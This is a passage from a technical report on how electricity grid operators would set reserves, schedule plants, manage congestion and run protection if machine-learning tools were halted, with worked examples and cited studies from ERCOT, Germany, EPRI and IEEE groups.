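| ERCOT, Texas | Monte Carlo simulation | Method continues, but needs new error data |
| MISO, central US | To be confirmed | Fixed requirements if a learned model sets them now |

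An assessor should ask MISO whether any machine-learning model helps set its reserves. Even if none does, the reserves would have to cover larger forecast errors if MISO stopped using neural networks to forecast demand.

Quantile regression and Monte Carlo simulation both estimate the size of forecast errors from past errors. After a halt, those past errors would come from forecasts the operator no longer has. The software would keep running but recommend too little reserve, so the need for new error data is easy to miss. If the software used the latest six months of errors, only about a sixth of its data would come from the fallback forecasts one month after the halt.

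Operators can prepare by running the fallback on past days with the weather forecasts available at the time, then storing the errors to load when the learned forecasts stop. Without such a record, multiplying the learned forecasts' errors by 1.5 is crude but better than using them unchanged.

### What better forecasts are worth, read in reverse

Researchers usually estimate the value of a better forecast by simulating unit commitment and dispatch twice, with the same plants and weather but different forecast errors, and comparing the costs. The difference is not necessarily the cost of losing the better forecast.

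That can work if the worse forecast in the study resembles the fallback and the operator would still have the same plants and rules. It tends to understate the cost if the study measured an improvement on today's forecasts. On the invented grid, for example, reducing the wind error from 900 to 600 MW would save about 590 MW of reserve, while increasing it to 1,200 MW would require about 700 MW more. The difference is larger in money, because operators use the cheapest reserve first.

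Britain's work on reserve setting gives a partial estimate of how much more reserve a grid would need if it stopped using machine learning. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes trial models built to replace reserve levels based on the time of day and week. The Smith Institute, which developed the models, later estimated in *National Energy System Operator* that the live version could save over 300 MW of reserve in each half-hour. Returning to the old method would therefore require about 300 MW more. This figure is the developer's own forecast, and it covers only the loss of the reserve-setting models. Any loss of accuracy in the demand, wind and solar forecasts would require further reserve.

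A dispute in Texas gives a more direct estimate of how forecast errors affect reserves. ERCOT's method covers errors in forecasts made six hours ahead, while the market monitor prefers to use forecasts made one hour ahead, which are more accurate. Using the six-hour forecasts adds more than 2,000 MW to the reserve, a member of the monitor's staff told S&P Global. The comparison applies to both larger and smaller errors, since only the assumptions about error change and the simulation stays the same. It doesn't predict the effect of a halt, because nobody has run ERCOT's simulation with errors from a fallback forecast.

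Texas also operated with smaller reserve requirements by accident. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) disclosed in July that the simulation had understated uncertainty because of mistakes in handling the forecast-error data and problems in the optimization. As a result, ERCOT's requirements for two kinds of reserve were about 3,700 MW too low in an average hour, more than two and a half times the increase calculated for the invented grid.

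ERCOT reported no reliability problems from the mistake. Spare capacity was higher than expected, partly because companies had built more batteries. The slower reserve was also cheap, so the market bought more of it than the plan required. McDonald and Reimers add that reserves never fell below 4,000 MW, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the old record. They conclude that ERCOT's simulation greatly overstates the risk. A year earlier, the IMM's *Comments on ERCOT’s 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) argued that the last 3,000 MW of the planned reserve added no reliability.

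The 2026 record supports the monitor's view for a grid with plenty of spare capacity. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a halt, because ERCOT's forecasts were working normally throughout. ERCOT kept the lower quantities for August, then raised one requirement from 1 September in a limited number of hours, mostly overnight (ERCOT, 2026). Texas's regulator was due to vote on the method for 2027 in November or December.

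### Germany's imbalances in June 2019

In Germany, forecast errors exceeded the reserve on 6, 12 and 25 June 2019. The country's four transmission operators needed up to 6,000 MW of balancing power on those days and had about 3,000 MW in reserve, according to Next Kraftwerke. They bought electricity on the market, had large customers reduce their use under contract, and imported power from neighbouring countries.

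The operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), found two main causes, weather and trading. On 6 and 12 June, a fast-moving low-pressure system with thunderstorms led to large errors in wind forecasts and smaller ones in solar forecasts. On 12 June, the main power exchange was also down for maintenance between 9 and 10 a.m., just as solar output was rising, so traders had few ways to correct their positions. The imbalance on 25 June was also severe, even though there was no large forecast error that day.

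The analysis pointed to a flaw in the incentives. Each German electricity supplier or trader has to balance what it buys and sells in every 15-minute period, and pays a penalty price for any gap. On these days, the penalty was lower than the market price of the missing electricity, so a company that was short of power could save money by leaving the operators to cover the gap. A pricing scheme for reserves had helped keep the penalty low. Germany abolished this scheme in July 2019 (*Regulatory Changes in Power Systems Explored with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

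The federal government told members of parliament that forecast errors by renewable operators were not the cause of the imbalances, and that 7,000 MW of generating capacity and flexible demand was still available on the market on 25 June (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, 2019). The energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020), later agreed that the imbalances were too severe to blame on plant failures or changes in renewable output. It found that five companies had failed to balance their accounts properly, and that some had included electricity in their generation forecasts that they didn't have.

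Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) reports that a separate investigation found 21 suspicious trading situations and that proceedings began against three companies.

Most likely, forecast errors started the problem on the first two days and the companies' behaviour made it much worse. It is therefore impossible to tell from June 2019 how large an imbalance a given forecast error will produce, but the episode shows why a halt could cause larger imbalances than the reserve formula predicts. Traders would lose their learned forecasts at the same time as the operators, and many would be short of power in the same hours. Before a halt, a regulator should check that the penalty for an imbalance always exceeds the market price.

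The shortage also affected other countries. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German power grid strained at several moments in June, cause unclear*, the operators said frequency fell throughout the interconnected European grid and they could manage only with their partners' support. They gave no figure for the fall. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report for Year 2019* (2020) found that frequency quality over the whole year stayed within the defined limits.

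ENTSO-E's data for the German control area also show fat tails in the imbalance that remained after reserves had responded, averaged over 15 minutes. The standard deviation was 93 MW in June and 53 MW in July, but the threshold for the worst 5% of shortages was almost the same, at 83 MW in June and 81 MW in July. Most of June was ordinary, and a few extreme periods raised its standard deviation. June had 12 of the year's 18 quarter-hours in which the shortage exceeded the wider of two warning limits. A reserve based on a typical month would not have covered them.

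### Spare capacity and the risk of a shortage

Germany had enough power plants in June 2019, so its operators could cover the shortfall by buying more power. A halt is more dangerous when every available plant is already running, because operators can't buy more reserve then and may have to disconnect customers.

Suppose the invented grid has 6,000 MW of capacity left after the operator has met the net-load forecast. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the chance of running short in a given hour would be less than one in a million before the halt and about 1 in 5,000 after it, so the halt would mainly cost money. With only 2,500 MW left, the chance would rise from 2.2% to 7.1%. In a year with 50 such hours, the expected time in shortage would rise from about 1 hour to 3.5 hours. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the risk would be higher in the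 6,000 MW case, where only a very large error can cause a shortage.

Estimates of shortage risk depend heavily on how much spare capacity the analyst expects to be available. In one Texas scenario, McDonald and Reimers count all spare capacity and use forecast errors from three hours ahead. They find 19.4 hours a year under a low-reserve warning, called a Watch, and 2.4 hours at the first emergency level, but no forced disconnections. Another comparison counts no spare capacity outside the reserve plan and finds 311 Watch hours even with ERCOT's preferred settings. Mago argues that capacity available in the past may be missing or out of reach when conditions are tight. In a halt, it would be sensible to plan between these two assumptions, and closer to ERCOT's, which excludes the extra capacity, on days of extreme heat or cold.

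The Texas regulator's *Review of Ancillary Services in the ERCOT Market* (PUCT, 2024) asked ERCOT to estimate the cost and the probability of each emergency level for several amounts of reserve. Regulators elsewhere could ask for the same estimates, including a version that uses errors from the fallback forecasts. That version would answer the question about a halt better than a general study could.

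The result also depends on the share of wind and solar power. The table keeps the demand error at 600 MW and varies the wind and solar errors. As in the first example, the halt raises demand and wind errors by a third and solar errors by half.

| Wind and solar on the grid | Errors before the halt (demand, wind, solar) | Net-load σ before and after | Extra three-sigma reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 600, 90, 60 MW | 610 and 814 MW | 610 MW |
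| Moderate | 600, 900, 600 MW | 1,240 and 1,700 MW | 1,390 MW |
| A lot | 600, 1,800, 1,200 MW | 2,245 and 3,105 MW | 2,580 MW |

A grid with little wind and solar power would need less than half as much extra reserve as the moderate one. It would be most at risk of a shortage on the hottest and coldest days, when demand is hard to forecast and few plants are idle. A grid with a lot of wind and solar could also run short at other times, for example on an autumn evening when the wind drops earlier than expected. ERCOT (2025) gave the growth of renewable power as one reason for increasing its reserves in 2026.

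Connections to other grids can make up for some of this. Germany could draw on its neighbours, while Mago stresses that Texas is an electrical island. An uncovered loss of 3,000 MW would lower frequency in Texas by about 0.44 Hz, based on NERC's figures.

Batteries can start covering a forecast error within seconds, but only until they run out. Operators can often replace the output of a failed power plant within an hour or so, whereas a wind forecast may stay wrong all evening. If wind output is 1,200 MW below forecast for six hours, the grid needs 7,200 megawatt-hours from elsewhere. Batteries that can deliver 1,200 MW for one hour would cover only a sixth of that. ERCOT's simulation doesn't yet fully account for this limit, according to Mago. An operator that plans to rely on batteries in a halt should count their stored energy as well as their power, and have slower plants ready to take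 over before the batteries run out.

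## Dispatch and congestion management without machine learning

The optimization solvers that schedule and dispatch power plants would keep running if all machine learning stopped. Researchers have used learned models to make solvers faster, but no large power market is publicly known to depend on those models. Congestion management would be affected more, because some newer tools that use machine learning let operators send more power over existing lines. Without these tools, the lines would carry less, and operators would have to make up the difference with more expensive plants.

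### The optimization behind commitment and dispatch

A solver needs an objective, the quantity it should minimize, and constraints, the conditions every solution must meet. In unit commitment the objective is the total cost over all plants and hours:

Cost = sum of (energy cost × output + hourly running cost × on + start-up cost × start)

"On" is 1 in every hour a plant runs and 0 otherwise, and "start" is 1 in the hour it starts. The main constraints are:

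- Power balance: the plants' total output equals net load in every hour.
- Plant limits: a running plant stays between its minimum and maximum output, changes output only so fast, and stays on or off for a minimum time.
- Reserve: the plants keep enough spare capacity to meet the requirement.
- Line limits: the flow on every line stays within its rating, both now and after any single failure on the contingency list.

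The line limits make the problem "security-constrained", in the engineers' phrase.

The on-or-off choices make the problem hard. Suppose net load is 350 MW. Plant A can produce up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and plant B can produce between 100 and 300 MW at $40. Ideally, A would produce 300 MW and B 50 MW, for $8,000 an hour, but B can't run that low. A has to drop to 250 MW so B can run at its 100 MW minimum, which raises the cost to $9,000 an hour.

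A mixed-integer programming solver reaches this answer by first allowing plants to be partly on. With B one-sixth on, the cost is $8,000, which is a lower bound on the cost of any real schedule. The solver then tries B fully off, which leaves 50 MW of demand unmet, and fully on, which costs $9,000. On a real grid it repeats this branching many thousands of times and stops when the cost of the best schedule it has found is within a set tolerance of the lower bound. With a tolerance of 0.25%, a grid that spends $10 million a day on generation would overpay by at most about $25,000 a day.

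Economic dispatch is much easier because the on-or-off choices are already settled. What remains is a linear program, which needs no branching.

Operators also revise commitments after the day-ahead market closes, and would do so more often if forecasts were worse. The New York Independent System Operator is developing a tool for this, according to the *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets. The tool determines whether to start additional slow plants or shift existing schedules, and how much battery energy to hold back for later hours. It follows the same principles as the market software, so it should be just as usable in a halt.

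### Learned shortcuts for the solver

An hourly three-day schedule for a grid with 51 thermal plants requires 3,672 on-or-off decisions, and large grids require tens of thousands. Operators solve nearly the same problem every day, so there are many past solutions to train a model on.

| Shortcut | What the model predicts | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint screening | Which line limits will affect the schedule | The solver starts with few limits, checks every flow and adds the limits it finds violated |
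| Warm start | A likely schedule for the solver to improve | Yesterday's schedule, or no starting point |
| Variable fixing | On-or-off decisions that are safe to settle in advance | The solver makes every decision |
| Solver replacement | The complete schedule | An ordinary solver |

*Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019), an early test on large networks that included versions of the French grid, shows a trade-off between speed and certainty. Constraint screening and warm starts together made the solver 4.3 times as fast. It could still prove that its answer was within tolerance, because a bad hint may slow it down but doesn't rule out the best schedule. Fixing variables in advance, which left the solver an average of only 6.3% of the on-or-off decisions, made it 10.2 times as fast. This removed the guarantee, though the researchers saw no loss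 of quality.

EPRI ran a competition in 2025 to encourage this kind of work. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning method, which estimates the probability that each plant should be on in each hour. The method fixes a plant on if the probability is above an upper threshold and off if it is below a lower one. The solver decides everything in between. Earlier methods mostly used the same thresholds for every plant, such as 10% and 90%. Fritz and colleagues set them separately for each plant, using past cases to find how much a wrong decision about it would cost. If a wrong decision would be expensive, they set the plant's thresholds further apart, so the solver decides about it more often.

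With these thresholds, the solver was 20.8 times as fast on average, and its schedules cost 0.48% more than the reference solutions. On the grid that spends $10 million a day, the difference would be $48,000 a day. Generation would therefore be slightly cheaper without machine learning, if the operator had time for the full calculation. The method also failed to find a workable schedule in 0.19% of test cases, or about once in 526 daily runs, so an operator that adopted it would still need the ordinary solver.

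A full halt might not stop this version of the method, because it predicts with k-nearest neighbours, which this report counts as conventional, like similar-day matching. The version Fritz and colleagues entered in the competition would stop, because it used CatBoost, a tree ensemble.

Replacing the solver entirely works much less well. In *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer neural network on more than 420,000 examples and came fourth of 123 teams. The network's raw schedules were workable in only about 31% of tests. One schedule matched the reference in 98.7% of its 3,672 decisions but still broke the rules on minimum running times, because about 48 decisions were wrong. After fixed rules repaired the schedules and an ordinary solver finished them, all were workable. About a fifth were cheaper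 than the solver's own schedules, which is possible because the solver stops once it is within 0.25% of the lowest possible cost.

Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, on the same problem. They examined its tendency to start too many plants and also used learned policies to guide a solver. Starting too many plants is safer than starting too few, because an unneeded plant wastes money while a missing one can leave demand unmet. Za'ter and colleagues deliberately trained their network to err toward starting too many.

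These results provide little evidence about a congested grid because the competition's test system has no line limits. It also assumes perfect forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. The closest work to a real market comes from GE Vernova, which makes grid software. According to the FERC agenda, the company used learned models to remove constraints that don't affect the schedule, which cut solving time by 87% in the best case. The agenda describes this work as research and development.

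If a market adopted such a shortcut, the effect of a halt would depend on how the operator had used the time it saved. Suppose the shortcut cut a one-hour calculation to three minutes. A halt would bring back the hour, which is tolerable for a day-ahead schedule. But if the operator had meanwhile added more batteries, smaller plants or extra contingencies to the model, the full calculation might now take five hours. Operators can have as little as three hours for important decisions during market operations, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026). The operator would then have to simplify the model or accept a wider tolerance. It should regularly time the full calculation with the learned hints switched off, because otherwise nobody will notice when it outgrows the time available.

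### Shift factors and redispatch

When the planned dispatch would overload a line, the operator changes which plants produce the power. This is called redispatch, and it depends on shift factors. A plant's shift factor for a line is the share of each extra megawatt from that plant that flows over the line. Engineers also call it a power transfer distribution factor. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this factor as the response of a line's flow to a change in power at one point on the grid. The control room calculates shift factors from the connections and electrical properties of the lines, without machine learning.

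Suppose a line is 100 MW over its limit. Plant A has a shift factor of 0.4 and plant B has one of 0.1. Moving 1 MW of production from A to B reduces the flow by 0.3 MW, so the operator has to move:

100 ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) = 333 MW

If power from B costs $30 per MWh more than power from A, this costs about $10,000 an hour. Each extra megawatt of capacity on the line would therefore save about $100 an hour, as long as these two plants are the cheapest way to relieve the congestion.

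The plant with the lowest price doesn't always relieve congestion at the lowest total cost. If plant C has a shift factor of −0.1, extra output there reduces the flow, and the operator needs to move only 200 MW from A to C. Using C would cost less overall than using B at any price up to $50 above A's.

An operator can do this for one line with a calculator and a printed list of shift factors. It is much harder when several lines are overloaded, because relieving one may overload another. The dispatch solver handles all of them together and would still do so in a full halt. When a line trips, power takes different routes, so the control room also has to recalculate the list.

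Operators are often limited more by time than by the difficulty of the calculations. North American transmission operators must assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes and in practice do so every five (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*). If a violation could set off cascading outages, they have 15 minutes to correct it, and they must disconnect customers if nothing else works. Moving 333 MW in 15 minutes means changing output by 22 MW a minute. If A and B can each change by only 10 MW a minute, they need 33 minutes, so the operator has to bring in other plants or batteries.

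Anderson and colleagues also report that operators choose a response by comparing a problem with ones they have seen before. Most operators come from field crews or naval power plants rather than engineering programs. They can usually tell whether an action will raise or lower a flow or voltage, but they have difficulty estimating by how much when the grid is in an unusual state. In those cases they rely on simulations such as contingency analysis, which would remain available under a halt.

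ERCOT says one of its more detailed programs, security-constrained optimal power flow, is so slow that it limits what staff can study in real time. ERCOT listed machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. If ERCOT adopted machine learning for this and then lost it, staff would go back to studying fewer cases.

### Changing the network instead of the power plants

Operators can also relieve a line by switching. Power divides among parallel paths according to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each path opposes the flow. At a large substation, lines meet at two or more busbars (heavy conductors), which breakers can connect or separate. Moving a line from one busbar to another, or disconnecting it, changes the paths and therefore how much power flows on each line. If switching removed the 100 MW overload in the example, the operator would save the $10,000 an hour that redispatch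 costs.

The number of choices makes this difficult. A substation with ten connections and two busbars allows 512 arrangements, and two such substations together allow more than 260,000. Some arrangements would also leave the grid unable to withstand the next failure. Learned models are attractive because they can shortlist promising actions without testing every combination.

RTE, the French transmission operator, has held competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Entrants submit software that has to keep a simulated grid running as demand changes and lines fail, mainly through switching and redispatch. Strong entries have often combined a neural network that suggests actions with a simulator that tests them before the software acts. A full halt would stop only the neural network. The simulator could test a fixed list of actions instead, though the list would probably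 leave out some unusual ones.

A conventional search is practical if it changes one substation at a time. Forty substations of the size above have 20,480 arrangements to test. If each power-flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second, one processor finishes in under four minutes, and contingency analysis can then check the best few. The search won't find solutions that need changes at several substations. Most control rooms also keep a list of switching actions that engineers have already studied. Using the list is faster, but it covers only familiar problems.

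TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's, has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests switching actions to manage the next day's congestion. An assessor would need to ask TenneT whether a learned model or an ordinary search produces the suggestions. In North America, a halt to machine learning in 2024 would have had very little effect on dispatch and congestion management, since NERC's survey found no operators past the testing stage.

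Three years before that survey, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, listed network reconfiguration as a good candidate for automation. They also wrote that control-room staff accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it fails. A tool that only suggests switching actions meets this condition easily, but one that operates breakers by itself would need a way to stop partway through a sequence and leave the grid in a safe state.

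Park and colleagues tested a faster kind of control, in which a neural network adjusts the electrical properties of lines within seconds of a fault. Across 105 simulated line faults, the controller reduced frequency fluctuations by about 53% on average. The tests used a simplified model with 54 nodes and 114 lines, although the paper's abstract refers to a real UK power grid. Operators would not have time to take over from such a controller, so each device would need a fixed setting to return to. That setting could be the line's normal one, which would leave the grid as stable as it was before the controller was installed.

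### Congestion forecasts and line ratings

Staff forecast congestion so that they can arrange redispatch early or postpone maintenance on a critical line. A learned model can forecast it from past patterns of weather and flows. Conventionally, staff put tomorrow's forecasts and plant schedule into the network model and run contingency analysis for each hour. With 1,000 contingencies, a full day takes 24,000 power-flow calculations, or about four minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Preparing the data would probably take longer than running the program.

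The weak point of this calculation is its local forecasts. If a wind farm with a shift factor of 0.4 produces 300 MW more than expected, and plants with no effect on the line reduce their output to match, the flow rises by 120 MW. Operators leave a margin for such errors. Suppose the error in a line's forecast flow has a standard deviation of 40 MW and the operator keeps twice that amount free. If a halt to machine learning raised the standard deviation by 30%, the margin would grow from 80 to 104 MW, and operators could schedule 24 MW less on the line.

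The larger loss could come from line ratings. A line's rating is the most power it can carry without overheating, sagging too low or damaging the metal. Current heats the line in proportion to its square, and air carries the heat away faster when it is cold or windy. For a line rated at 1,000 MW in air at 40°C with a light wind of 0.6 metres per second, and with a maximum conductor temperature of 75°C, a rough formula is:

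Rating = 1,000 × √((75 − air temperature) ÷ 35) × (wind speed ÷ 0.6)^¼

It ignores sunlight and treats the wind as blowing across the line. A static rating assumes the same hot, nearly still weather all season. An ambient-adjusted rating uses the actual or forecast air temperature, and a dynamic rating also uses wind and other conditions along the line.

| Rating method | Weather used | Rating |
|---|---|---|
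| Static | 40°C, 0.6 m/s | 1,000 MW |
| Ambient-adjusted | 20°C, 0.6 m/s | 1,250 MW |
| Dynamic | 20°C, 1.2 m/s | 1,490 MW |

In this weather, falling back from a dynamic to an ambient-adjusted rating would reduce the line's capacity by 240 MW, and falling back to a static rating would reduce it by 490 MW. At $100 an hour for each megawatt, these losses would cost about $24,000 and $49,000 an hour when the line was full, and nothing when it had spare capacity.

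A full halt to machine learning wouldn't necessarily end dynamic line ratings. Sensors can measure the wind, the line's temperature or its sag, and a heat equation can turn the readings into a rating. Operators are more likely to use learned models to estimate conditions between sensors or forecast the next day's rating. An operator that lost only the forecast could plan with ambient-adjusted ratings and use the extra capacity when sensor readings showed it was available. By then, it might already have started an expensive plant it didn't need.

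US transmission providers should have ambient-adjusted ratings, because FERC's Order No. 881 requires them. These ratings need only a temperature forecast, which the physics-based weather models can supply, and a table for each line. Dynamic ratings are less established. In July 2026, FERC was still asking companies whether their projects were pilots or covered a whole system, and whether the benefits had matched expectations.

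Static ratings can be too high in extreme heat. At 43°C, the same formula gives 956 MW, so an operator who returned to the static rating could overload the line by 44 MW. A fallback for hot weather should therefore keep the temperature adjustment.

### Assistants and agents for operators

Language models can help operators less directly, by finding the right procedure, explaining the state of the grid or suggesting a response. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, presents eGridGPT, a research platform for control rooms. The report discusses linking AI agents to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and calls for rigorous testing and human oversight.

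One potential use in ERCOT's August 2025 paper is a model that recommends emergency actions, including when to disconnect customers. ERCOT notes that language models lack grid-specific training data and aren't adapted to physical principles. The models have improved a great deal since then.

The largest public effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, energy and national security. Its grid projects are at different stages, but the public descriptions are of research and planned tests rather than live control-room use:

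- In February 2026, PNNL described a proposed national AI platform to support grid operators in real time. The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads the work. The developers plan to train the model on grid control data and records of past disturbances, and then have operators test it.
- In July, PNNL (2026) announced early-stage awards for designing and demonstrating research methods. One of its projects aims to improve decisions about planning and operating power systems.
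- ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) reports that Arizona State University will lead the development of a tool for planning scenarios.
- NLR's *Genesis Mission*, a page from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists a University of Alaska Fairbanks project on real-time AI for the state's utilities.
- In September, Brookhaven Lab announced a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop GridFM, a foundation model for electric grids. The goal is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan for new loads.

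An Energy Department official also said that AI systems can reduce the need to shut off customers' power in a heat wave by more than 50% (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*). The article names no utility or test behind the figure, so planning around it would be unwise.

GridFM's target gives some idea of the work conventional methods would have to take over. At a hundredth of a second each, a billion simple power-flow calculations would take one processor core 116 days, or 116 cores one day, which is a modest amount of computing. But if planners also had to test 1,000 contingencies in every scenario, the job would take 116,000 cores for a day. Without GridFM, they would study fewer scenarios, chosen by judgement, as they do now. This might lead to a worse choice of new lines in five years' time, but it wouldn't affect current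 dispatch.

An assistant built on a commercial language model would stop working even if only general-purpose models were halted. GridFM should keep running in that case because it specializes in electric grids, unless a government order covered all "foundation models".

Some AI agents depend on conventional software, which makes them easier to replace. According to FERC's agenda, Argonne National Laboratory has built one that takes a planner's question in ordinary language, writes the code for a study and runs it on existing programs. One of those programs is UnitCommitment.jl, an open-source tool for scheduling power plants. If the agent stopped working, engineers could still write the code and run the same program, though a study that took the agent minutes might take them days.

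*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar division of work in any critical operation. A generative model produces plausible answers, but a grid needs answers that obey hard limits, which a prompt can't enforce. The paper proposes surrounding the model with optimization, stress tests, monitoring and a fallback, and assigning each warning signal a planned response and a named person. If a control room followed this design, the solver would check every action the model proposed and would still be there if the model were lost.

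Existing agents often fall short of that. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power systems and three other fields. It reports too little human oversight, limited monitoring while the agents run, and no guarantee of safe behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. It also reports a gap between research benchmarks and the requirements of real operations.

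Without an assistant, operators would rely on written procedures, study software and nearby colleagues. Finding a procedure might take a few minutes longer, which could matter when an overload must be cleared within 15 minutes. Long use of an assistant could also weaken operators' ability to work without it. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some critical tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. Operators learn to recognize problems by handling them, so those who have always followed an assistant's suggestions would have less experience to draw on.

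### Replacement times and lost capacity

The table gives planning estimates for an operator that has installed each replacement. The capacity figures are for the example line with a static rating of 1,000 MW, on a mild day with some wind.

| Learned tool | Public evidence of use | Conventional replacement | Time needed | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver shortcuts | Test systems and vendor research | Full mixed-integer calculation | About 4 to 20 times as long as with the shortcut | None |
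| Faster real-time network studies | Potential use at ERCOT, August 2025 | Fewer studies with the existing program | Same time for each study as before adoption | None, if staff study the critical cases |
| Switching suggestions | Competitions; TenneT's method to be confirmed | Prepared list or single-substation search | Minutes | Up to 100 MW of relief |
| Congestion forecast | To be confirmed for each operator | Contingency analysis using tomorrow's forecasts | Minutes, plus data preparation | About 24 MW |
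| Forecast of dynamic ratings | To be confirmed for each operator | Ambient-adjusted ratings | Immediate, if the tables are loaded | About 240 MW |
| Operator assistant | Research and planned tests | Procedures, study software and colleagues | Minutes to days | None directly |

If a full halt removed the switching suggestions, the congestion forecast and the dynamic rating in the same hour, the operator could be about 360 MW short of room on this line. At $100 an hour for each megawatt, making up the shortfall would cost about $36,000 an hour. But the operator would have to move more than 1,200 MW from plant A to plant B, which is more than two plants of ordinary size could handle. It would have to use plants with less favourable shift factors, at a higher cost, and disconnect customers if those ran out.

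## Fault detection and equipment monitoring without machine learning

Operators may have 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line, but a short circuit must be disconnected within about a tenth of a second. Protective relays do this automatically. Halting all machine learning would barely affect them, because nearly all relays in service compare measurements with fixed settings.

Learned models matter more in slower work, such as finding a failing transformer or a tree growing towards a line weeks before it causes a fault (a short circuit or similar failure). The grid would keep running without these models, but weaknesses would build up unnoticed.

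### How relays decide

Overcurrent relays are the default on local distribution lines, according to Martinez-Velasco, Serrano-Fontova and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults*. They trip a breaker when the current exceeds a set value, called the pickup. Many wait for a time that depends on the size of the current. One standard curve is:

Seconds to trip = T × 0.14 ÷ ((current ÷ pickup)^0.02 − 1)

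If the setting T is 0.1, the relay trips in about 1 second at twice the pickup current and in 0.3 seconds at ten times the pickup current. Because of the delay, a relay closer to the fault can trip first, so fewer customers lose power.

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If 1,000 amperes (A) enter and 980 A leave, the difference is probably measurement error. If only 400 A leave, the rest is escaping through a fault. On a long line, the relays at the two ends need a communication link to make this comparison.

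Distance relays, the most common kind on transmission lines, divide voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is. PSRC Working Group C43's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by a group of protection engineers in the professional association IEEE, gives the settings for a 6 km line in Colombia. The conventional setting for an immediate trip was 2.23 ohms, or 85.7% of the line's reactance (the main part of its opposition to alternating current). The whole line therefore has a reactance of about 2.60 ohms. Suppose that the relay measures 8,650 volts and 5,000 A during a fault. Ignoring resistance:

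Reactance to the fault = 8,650 ÷ 5,000 = 1.73 ohms

Distance to the fault = 1.73 ÷ 2.60 × 6 km = 4 km

The relay trips at once because 1.73 ohms is below the 2.23-ohm limit for immediate tripping. A reading of 3 ohms would put the fault beyond the far end of the line, so the relay would wait, typically for a few tenths of a second, to let a relay closer to the fault act first. The limit for immediate tripping is set short of the far end so that a small measurement error doesn't disconnect a healthy line.

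These calculations need accurate records. The Colombian relay failed to trip during a fault that blacked out part of the country's grid, and its readings didn't match the line length in the protection study. The utility corrected the length and recalculated the settings. The error didn't involve machine learning, and engineers could find it by comparing two numbers.

### Learned models in relays

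In 2023 the IEEE group knew of only two uses of AI in service for protection. One was the software that chose new settings for the Colombian line. It tested candidate settings on simulated faults and reduced the immediate zone from 2.23 to 1.85 ohms, which helped raise the performance score from 27.8% to 50.2%. The software combines a search algorithm with rules that engineers wrote, so a full halt wouldn't stop it. The relay also doesn't need the software once the settings are loaded.

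The other use is a small neural network inside a commercial relay. Many faults affect only one of a line's three conductors, called phases, and soon disappear, so the relay disconnects that phase and reconnects it about a second later. Sometimes the other two phases keep a weak arc burning. If the relay reconnects the phase before the arc goes out, the fault returns and the relay has to disconnect the line for longer. The neural network uses the voltage to estimate whether the arc has gone out.

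The neural network is only one of several criteria, and the others use fixed formulas. If engineers had to switch off the network, they could rely on the other criteria or wait for a fixed time. In one of the group's examples, detecting the end of the arc would have cut the wait from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds, so without any detection the wait would be 0.7 seconds longer. Switching off the whole relay because it contains a neural network would be far more dangerous. An assessor should ask the manufacturer whether the network can be disabled separately.

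The list covers only products the group knew about, and it is three years old. PSRC Working Group C43 has approval to produce an updated edition, which an assessor should check for newer products.

### Very high accuracy on simulated faults

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 studies and found that most relied on simulated data and few used real fault recordings or hardware tests. These studies therefore provide little evidence that learned models are ready to replace relays.

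*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment by many of the same researchers, shows how misleading a high score can be. The researchers tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults. All three scored above 0.999 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a detector separates faults from normal operation. The researchers then set each detector to raise false alarms in about 0.1% of the 20-millisecond windows without a fault, and counted the windows with a fault that it missed.

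| Detector | Fault windows missed | Faults followed by a false alarm | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 0.007% | 11.3% | 1.3 ms |
| Neural network | 0.008% | 12.7% | 1.5 ms |
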